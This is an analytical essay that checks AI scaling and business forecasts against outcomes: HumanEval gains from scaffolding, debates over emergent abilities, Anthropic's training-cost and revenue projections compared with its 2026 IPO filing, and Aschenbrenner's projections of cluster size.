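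*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) raised GPT-4's coding score from 80 to 91 percent without retraining the model. GPT-4 wrote a program, wrote its own tests and ran them. If a test failed, it wrote a short note about what had gone wrong and tried again with the note in its prompt. It never saw the benchmark's hidden tests, and only its final answer counted.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reached 92.7 percent with a more elaborate search. GPT-4 proposed several programs, and the system ran and scored each one, partly using GPT-4's own rating. The system then continued from the most promising programs until it succeeded or used up its budget. Both methods make each use of the model more expensive but add nothing to the training cost.

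| System | HumanEval score | Main difference from OpenAI's own test of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tested by OpenAI | 67.0% | None |
| GPT-4, tested by Shinn and colleagues | 80% | Probably the further training that OpenAI gave the released version |
| GPT-4 with Reflexion | 91% | Self-written tests and repeated attempts |
| GPT-4 with tree search | 92.7% | Search over many candidate programs |
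| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | A new model, answering in a single attempt |

By mid-2024 models no longer needed such aids. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports 92.0 percent for that model and 90.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the former on a single attempt with no solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training cost. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, excluding Anthropic's wider research, and that its training did not involve any larger or more expensive model. On Lohn's curve, a budget of $10 million to $100 million corresponds to a score of 64 to 74 percent.

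OpenAI's forecast was accurate because the company used the same methods for GPT-4 as for the small models in the fit. Its curve shows what those methods would achieve with more compute. Lohn's figures for $1 billion and $1 trillion also assume that methods stay the same. No developer has tested those figures, because developers changed their methods before spending that much. Before he published his curve, it was already out of date as a guide to the scores the field would reach at a given budget.

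Algorithmic progress accounts for some of the gap between the curve and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. Amodei guesses that better methods and hardware together cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 5.7 over the 15 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, it would match a run of about $170 million with GPT-4's methods. OpenAI's formula gives a score of 76 percent for a run of that size.

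That is still far below 92 percent. The comparison is rough because the formula describes only 23 problems, but it suggests that general efficiency gains explain only a small part of the improvement. The rest probably came from training aimed at code, both in the choice of data and in the later stages. A curve fitted to smaller models related to GPT-4 could not have accounted for either.

Some of the rise may also come from newer models having seen HumanEval's solutions in training, since the benchmark has been public since 2021. OpenAI found that it had accidentally mixed parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, into GPT-4's training data, and dropped that benchmark from its results. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 98 percent on HumanEval and GPT-5.1 at 95. On HumanEval+, a version with stricter tests, GPT-5.1 leads with 87 percent to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77. Even Qwen3-8B,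 an open model with about 8 billion parameters, gets 89 percent on the original, so HumanEval is now of little use for ranking the best models.

The same problem affected an outside forecaster's predictions of GPT-4's results, which were based on public scaling laws. The forecaster expected 79.4 percent on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86.4. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, the forecaster called the method's neglect of algorithmic advances its biggest limitation.

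### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

OpenAI's coding forecast required problems that small models could already solve occasionally. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that extrapolation fails for emergent abilities, which they defined as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have. The smaller models' scores on these abilities therefore show no trend to extend. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples.

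Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Lohn explains the argument using the example of multiplication. A model writes the product one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose the product has ten digits, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right, independently of the others.

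| Chance of getting each digit right | Correct digits on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As the average rises from five correct digits to eight, the all-or-nothing score reaches only 11 percent, but it then climbs to 90 percent as the average rises to 9.9. A researcher who plotted only the last column would see a sudden jump, even though the model had improved steadily.

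The same reasoning explains why OpenAI's formula uses a logarithm. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar formula from the loss on each token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is the sum of their losses. If every token's loss falls towards zero as the same power of model size *N*, then:

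−ln(pass rate) = *c* × *N*^(−*α*)

The constant *c* is the sum of the contributions of all the tokens, so a longer answer needs a larger model to reach the same pass rate. Researchers can also use the formula to make forecasts while the score still looks like zero, if they can measure very low pass rates. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, but tens of thousands of attempts would give a usable estimate of its pass rate.

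When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, most of the jumps they examined became smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they accepted that some jumps might be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models. Their claim was about predictability, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that they did not object to all-or-nothing scores as such.

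The main evidence against a purely scoring-based explanation comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du and colleagues tested models at intermediate points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they recorded two continuous measures: the probability each model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three measures nevertheless began to improve only once the model's loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain threshold.

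Du and colleagues therefore proposed to define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This would help forecasters somewhat, because they can predict loss well, but they can find the loss at which an ability appears only after some model has reached it.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further complication with multiple-choice tests to the probabilities that models give to wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 30 to 40 percent, but also raises that of one wrong option from 25 to 45 percent. The larger model will answer incorrectly because the wrong option is now more probable than the right one. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

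Experiments on small models suggest that individual skills can appear abruptly even when average loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open research models, and found that whether a skill has appeared varies at random between training runs that differ only in their starting values, and between points in the same run. It links the jumps to particular attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model uses to make its next prediction. Larger models learn these patterns sooner on average. The average loss can still fall smoothly if a model learns thousands of such skills at different times.

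Some of these jumps are preceded by warning signs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and studied when each learned to continue a repeated pattern. A simpler component of the model always has to form first, and when it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the skill. The median warning time was about 15 percent of the training run. In one artificial language, however, the component was useful on its own, and predicting the skill from it alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the model couldn't learn the skill. Checking for other parts of the mechanism as well eliminated these false alarms. The method therefore depends on understanding how a model performs the skill, which researchers rarely do for large models.

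*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. For forecasting economic value, the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one, because a customer has no use for a ten-digit answer with only eight digits right. Steady progress on a finer measure is still a useful early sign. Lohn suggested breaking valuable or dangerous tasks into subtasks that follow power laws, then working out the level at which the whole task becomes possible.

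### Predicting scores from small runs

Forecasts of benchmark scores from small runs have improved since GPT-4 but are still less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolate reliably. Reported errors range from about 2 percentage points to more than 20, depending mainly on whether the small models can already do the task.

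The lowest error comes from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the training histories of publicly available models. The network predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. But it needs past scores that have begun to change, so it is not suited to tasks on which every small model scores zero.

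*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with that case by adding hints to each question and varying how much they reveal. A small model that scores close to zero without hints improves smoothly as the hints reveal more. The researchers fit one formula to both the amount of help and the training compute, then use it to predict how a larger model will do with no hints. For the largest model in each family, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard curve based on compute alone. An error of 21 points is too large to be much use in planning a training run. The 4.3-point error is close to what Bhagia and colleagues achieved on tasks their small models could already do.

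Researchers still disagree about whether to predict loss before predicting benchmark accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues made far worse predictions when they skipped that step, but *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly to the training budget, and extended the formula to cover models trained on different amounts of text per parameter. The quality of the small runs may matter as much as the choice of formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that even models with a few million parameters follow regular scaling laws for loss if researchers tune each one carefully, though it advises caution in extrapolating from those laws.

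Most of these methods share the main weakness of Lohn's extrapolation, because they assume that larger models will be trained in much the same way as the small ones. Researchers have partly addressed this by fitting a single law to about 100 public models from many developers. They assumed that all the models improve along the same few dimensions of ability, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Such a law can describe a new family once a few of its models exist, but forecasters can't use it to predict how efficient next year's methods will be.

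## Anthropic's forecasts of billion-dollar models and their revenue

Eight months before Lohn published his curve, Anthropic was asking investors to fund a billion-dollar model. TechCrunch obtained the slides in spring 2023, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* lists the main figures. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model provisionally called Claude-Next, which would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. It estimated that training would take 10²⁵ FLOP. It wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

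Amodei gave further cost forecasts in 2024 interviews with Ezra Klein of the New York Times in April, Norwegian sovereign wealth fund head Nicolai Tangen in June, and podcaster Lex Fridman in November. He added a forecast about programming in his March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023, investor slides | $1 billion over 18 months for a model ten times more capable; automation of large parts of the economy could begin; nobody catches the leaders of 2025/26 |
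| August 2023 | Models cost over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in 2025 |
| April 2024 | About $100 million for current models, about $1 billion for those in training, $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
| June 2024 | $10 billion to $100 billion between 2025 and 2027, with a good chance of models better than most people at most things |
| November 2024 | About $1 billion now, a few billion in 2025, over $10 billion in 2026, clusters of $100 billion by 2027 |
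| March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve |

Between August 2023 and November 2024, Anthropic pushed back its forecast for a $10 billion model from 2025 to 2026. The company was raising money throughout this period, and its forecasts of very expensive models helped explain why it needed so much.

### What a training cost includes

Amodei mostly gave round figures for the cost of "a model", which could mean any of these:

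- The computation for the final training run, at rental prices or as a share of the hardware's purchase price.
- All the computation behind the model, including experiments, abandoned runs and later training on instructions and feedback.
- The whole project, which adds the researchers' pay and the cost of data.
- The purchase of the cluster, meaning the chips and other equipment that perform the run. The developer can use the cluster again for other models.

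Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated several of these costs for GPT-4 in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). The final training run used up about $40 million of hardware and electricity, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of the leading models they examined in detail.

Amodei's figures from November 2024 make the most sense as cluster prices, which is how he described the $100 billion for 2027. At GPT-4's twenty-to-one ratio of cluster price to final run cost, a $1 billion cluster corresponds to a final run of about $50 million, close to the "few $10M's" he later gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A $100 billion cluster would correspond to a $5 billion run. These conversions are rough because the ratio changes with the length of the run and the share of the cluster it uses.

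The figures in the investor slides don't describe a single training run either. At the cloud prices Lohn used for GPT-4, 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost between $24 million and $71 million. More than nine-tenths of the $1 billion must therefore have gone to other things, such as experiments, staff or other models.

The planned compute was only about four times what Google had used for PaLM a year earlier, and half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Anthropic may have prepared the slides before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In any case, Anthropic did not promise in the slides to use ten times GPT-4's training compute.

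### What the largest runs cost

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI expected costs to rise much more slowly than Amodei did. They found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and calculated that it would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Costs would have had to grow tenfold a year to get from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025.

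Even forecasts from within Epoch AI differed widely. Meyer published a projection from the group that the hardware cost of the most expensive model, excluding salaries, would reach $140 billion by 2030. Sevilla called it "a naive extrapolation" rather than a considered forecast. If costs start at GPT-4's $40 million in 2023 and grow 2.4-fold a year, they reach only about $18 billion by 2030.

Anthropic's models in this period cost far less than a billion dollars to train. After Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its release in February 2025, Anthropic told him that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, though future ones would be much bigger. Other companies spent more on single runs. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million.

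Developers rarely publish the cost of their largest training runs, but Anthropic's accounts set an upper limit on what its runs cost. In October 2026 the company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for 2025 at $7.3 billion. This total covers all of the company's work, including answering customers' requests, so no training run that year can have cost it $10 billion.

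A week later Anthropic added figures for the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure expenses in the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, from the same period a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The total was therefore about $18.8 billion. A single run of more than $10 billion would have used more than half of that, which is unlikely for a company that released several models in those months.

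| Year | Amodei's forecasts | Evidence on final runs | Wider spending at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over $1 billion | A few tens of millions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About $3.4 billion in operating costs |
| 2025 | A few billion to $10 billion | About $490 million for Grok 4 | $7.3 billion for all compute |
| 2026 | $5 billion to over $10 billion | No figure from Anthropic | About $18.8 billion for all compute in nine months |

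Amodei's figures for 2025 were too high by a factor of between four and twenty as forecasts of the cost of the final training run, if Grok 4 was among the year's most expensive models. They were much closer to a leading developer's total spending on computation. The deadline for the forecast of $100 billion clusters is the end of 2027. Epoch AI's trend has been a better guide to the cost of a single run, and people who planned around "a $10 billion model" in 2025 would have overestimated what a competitor needed to spend to train one good model.

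### Capability and the lead over competitors

Anthropic did not say how it would measure its promised tenfold gain in capability. The 18-month period it gave ended around October 2024. By then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed about a quarter as many HumanEval problems as GPT-4 had in OpenAI's own test, but another benchmark would give a different ratio. If Anthropic meant ten times the training compute of the best existing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still fell short in 2025, using less than five times the compute Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.

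The statement that such models "could begin" to automate large parts of the economy is also hard to refute. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers worldwide produced about $40 trillion of value in 2025, according to Mint's report on the share offering. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's annual rate of sales was about 0.2 percent of that sum. Customers presumably pay less than the work is worth to them, but even if they got ten dollars' worth of work for every dollar, Claude would account for only about 2 percent of the total. Automation has begun, mostly in software, but Anthropic's sales are far too small to show that automation covers a large part of the economy.

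Amodei made a more specific forecast about coding, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by September 2025 at the latest. In October 2025 he said this was already true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. In the amended filing a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026.

This supports the forecast for only one company, which makes the model and has a strong incentive to use it. Amodei's original statement was not limited to that company, and it predicted the change too early for programming in general. The share of code that a model writes is also a poor measure of the labour it saves, because people still decide what to build and check whether the code works.

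The prediction about competitors has been less accurate so far, though it mostly concerns the years after 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, says that Anthropic "struggled" relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. Users disliked several of its recent models, while OpenAI's new one impressed them. A company with one of the best models of 2026 can therefore lose ground within months.

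The economist Brad DeLong expects AI developers' leads over their rivals to stay short. A rival can train a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one (distillation), and openly available models push prices down. He has in mind competitors such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with strong, cheap open models. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, he compares the business to airlines, which are extremely useful to passengers but make little profit.

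The 2023 claim was about several "companies", so it can still hold if the leaders overtake one another. It fails only if a developer outside the leading group catches up. Anthropic still expects a mechanism that could produce a lasting lead. Mowshowitz describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and he reads the filing as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The 2023 slides also described Claude-Next as an algorithm for "AI self-teaching".

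### Revenue

Fast-growing companies often report a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives most of the early figures for Anthropic. The July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the two latest come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

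| Date | Run rate |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million |
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
| July 2025 | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | About $71 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion |

Anthropic's booked revenue is lower than its run rate. It was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The 2025 figure is about half the year-end run rate because most of the growth came late in the year. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic booked $33.24 billion, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Four times that quarter's revenue is $68 billion, close to the $71 billion run rate at the end of the quarter, so the two measures are consistent.

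Growth has slowed since the spring. The run rate rose by more than 50 percent between April and May 2026, then took about four months to rise by another 50 percent. In October it rose by 14 percent, which is still very fast for a company this size. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter partly to users' opinions of the models, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer.

Anthropic's own revenue targets proved far too low. In October 2025 it was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion in the best case. Reuters learned of these targets from people familiar with the matter, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* repeats them. A year later, the company's run rate was three to four times those figures. A month after setting those targets, Anthropic had a goal of $70 billion in revenue for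 2028, according to *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Its run rate had passed $70 billion by September 2026, though its booked revenue for a full year has not reached that amount.

Amodei and his colleagues therefore overestimated the cost of individual models and underestimated how much customers would pay for them. Both errors made their forecasts for Anthropic's business too pessimistic.

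Some of this revenue is weaker evidence of useful work. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic traces 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue to customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Some developers also pay for Claude's answers to train competing models, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* calls the size of the distillation business unresolved. Anthropic is trying to stop distillation and would lose some sales if it succeeded.

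The revenue is also fairly concentrated. Five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google are also large shareholders in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so Anthropic can pay them with money they invested.

Investors nevertheless expect much higher sales. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 per share in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, or about 18 times its October run rate. In the 2023 slides, Anthropic had sought funding at a valuation of $4.1 billion and wanted to raise $5 billion over two years. The shares that Anthropic itself sold in the offering raised about $79 billion before fees.

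### Where the compute money went

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. It includes cloud fees, data centre rent, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The company runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it allocates that pool among training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated the split from the company's accounts.

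| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue remaining once Anthropic has paid to serve customers | 12% | 85% |
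| The same share with partners' fees and marketing also deducted | 2% | 66% |

Training and research took about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in 2026. This is an upper limit on what Anthropic spent to train its models, because it includes unsuccessful experiments and its own use of Claude.

Revenue rose 14-fold while serving costs rose only 2.3-fold, partly because operation became cheaper. But Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. A company that can't serve all its customers has less reason to cut prices, so some of the margin may disappear when more chips arrive.

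Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. It said a main reason for the loss was $5 billion of computing capacity on short contracts, which cost significantly more than long ones. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third, based on that quarter's figures.

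These operating results are a better measure of the business than the net loss of $104 billion that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains, the notes become more valuable when the company does, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though Anthropic has spent no cash.

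### Whether each model repays its cost

Anthropic's operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025. Amodei argued in 2025 that a developer can report growing losses like these while each of its models makes money. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) goes through Amodei's example, in which each model brings in twice its training cost the following year and its successor costs ten times as much.

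| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each year's accounts include the sales of one model and the cost of a much larger one. If the developer then kept its budget at $10 billion in the fourth year, it would make a $10 billion profit on $20 billion in revenue.

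Dubach objects that the argument depends on customers continuing to pay for each improvement, that cheap open models can shorten the time in which a new model can be sold at a high price, and that the last investment may never pay off if progress disappoints.

The last model matters most because it costs about nine times as much as all its predecessors together. If the $10 billion model in the example brings in $5 billion in revenue, the developer loses $5 billion on it, far more than the $1.1 billion combined profit from the two earlier models. Past profits therefore give investors little protection if the next model fails.

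Anthropic doesn't publish accounts for individual models, but its half-year figures allow a rough check. In the first half of 2025 it had about $140 million left after serving customers. That would have covered the final run of a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not the $1.2 billion or more of compute that went into training, research and internal use in the same six months. Partner fees and marketing reduced the $140 million to about $23 million.

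The same calculation a year later has a very different result. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, which is more than its whole compute bill for 2025. Staff costs would reduce this surplus, and some of the models it was selling were trained in 2026 rather than 2025. But the comparison suggests that its recent models have earned back their development costs. When Amodei made the argument in 2025, it was true of Anthropic only if a model's cost included little more than its final training run.

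### Buyers who wait for a certain quality

Revenue rose 14-fold between the two half-years, while spending on compute nearly quadrupled. A simple economic model can explain how sales might grow so much faster than spending. It assumes that each buyer has a minimum quality below which an AI model is useless to them, perhaps because checking its work takes longer than doing the work, and that they adopt the AI model as soon as it passes that threshold. If many buyers have similar thresholds, a small improvement brings in many customers at once.

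The model also shows how much a profit-maximising developer should spend. Let *C* be the training cost, and suppose quality rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in *C*. Let *V* be what the developer would earn over the model's life, after serving costs, if every buyer adopted it. Then:

profit = *V* × (share of buyers whose threshold the model has passed) − *C*

Near the current level of quality, let *s* be the share of buyers that the next tenfold increase in cost would win. Profit is highest when the last dollar of training cost brings in one dollar of earnings, which gives:

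*C* = *V* × *s* / 2.3

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. If *V* is $100 billion and a tenfold increase would win 10 percent of buyers, the best budget is about $4.3 billion. If it would win 30 percent, the best budget is about $13 billion. This calculation excludes the developer's existing customers, because they would stay without the improvement.

Nobody knows where the thresholds are until buyers have tried the model. Lower loss or higher test scores may have brought in customers before, but the next group of buyers may want something different, such as fewer rare errors. The calculation also leaves out competitors. If a rival offers the same quality, the two have to share the buyers or lower their prices, which reduces *V*. If customers would switch to a better rival, a developer may also have to spend more just to keep the ones it has.

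### Buying compute before the demand exists

A developer must choose its budget well before it knows how many customers a new model will attract. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In his 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that profit in this business results largely from errors in predicting demand. A developer that underestimates demand makes a profit because paying work fills all its chips, but it has too little capacity left for research. If it overestimates demand, it pays for chips it can't use.

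He illustrated the danger with a company whose revenue has been growing tenfold a year. If it buys enough computing power to match an expected $1 trillion in revenue, it would go bankrupt even if it earned $800 billion. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold a year, or if the growth came a year late. This is why he was buying less compute than his capability forecasts might seem to justify. He was much more confident that very capable models would arrive within a few years than that customers would adopt them on schedule.

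Anthropic had too little capacity in 2026, and the short contracts it signed to make up the shortage helped turn a quarterly profit into a loss. Its long contracts carry a larger risk. By November its commitments totaled about $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

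Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five computing contracts with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue run rate in October was $81 billion, so its sales would have to grow by more than a quarter to cover those payments alone, which would take a few months at its recent rate of growth. If growth stopped, the company could end its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it would still owe Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it used their chips.

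## Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of clusters, revenue and AGI

Amodei holds back on buying compute because customers may adopt AI later than he expects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was more confident that sales would keep up. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) extended trends in computing, spending and electricity to 2030. He called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, would arrive by 2027. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he was an investor in AI, so he had a financial interest in the boom he predicted.

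### Adding orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner sets out his method in the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he counts three kinds of progress:

- Training compute for the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold.
- Algorithmic progress had added about the same again, according to Epoch AI's measurements.
- "Unhobbling" is his word for changes that get more out of a model after its main training. Examples are training on human feedback, letting the model reason in steps before it answers, and giving it tools.

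He counts only the first two in his total. Each grows 3.2-fold a year, so together they raise effective compute tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. He then compares the gain he expects after GPT-4 with the gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic progress | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
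| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling, outside the sum | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner describes the second period as four years, which at one order of magnitude a year would give four orders, but his best guess is five. Most of the difference arises because the period is more than five years long, from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022 to the end of 2027. His best guess also depends on the larger of his two compute figures, which he describes only as plausible.

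Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a developer with 100,000 times as much effective compute could train an equally good model in about a minute.

The yearly rate agrees well with later measurements. Crox found in his report card on Cotra's forecast that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. This support is only partly independent because the period overlaps with the years Aschenbrenner based his trends on, and both men relied on Epoch AI's data.

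Aschenbrenner translates effective compute into ability by comparing models with schoolchildren. He likens GPT-2 to roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argues that another step of the same size could produce models as capable as experts with doctorates. Unhobbling would turn them from chatbots into something like remote colleagues, able to work on a project alone for weeks.

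### The largest cluster

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projects the size of the largest training cluster, measured in H100-equivalents. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| About 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| About 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
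| About 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| About 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner's cost figures are for building the cluster. He rejects the usual $100 million estimate for GPT-4 because it counts only a few months' rent, and nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months. His own figure assumes $25,000 for each H100 and another $25,000 per chip for the building, networking, cooling and power, which comes to $500 million for 10,000 chips. At the same $50,000 per chip, 100 million chips would cost $5 trillion. He lowers this to about $1 trillion by assuming that a dollar buys 35 percent more computing each year.

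Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was very accurate. In September, Epoch AI listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre, at about 946 MW. By November, Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Both figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add roughly a fifth.

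The number of chips and the cost also fit the forecast. Epoch AI expects a later stage of Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.8 million H100s, draw 1,531 MW and cost $58 billion. At the same ratios, 946 MW corresponds to the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s and a cost of $36 billion. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 3.2-fold in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

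However, a data centre may not be a single training cluster. Developers also use these sites to serve customers, and SpaceX has agreed to let Anthropic use Colossus 2. The forecast was right about how large a site companies would build, but the data don't show that anyone has trained a single model on a million H100-equivalents.

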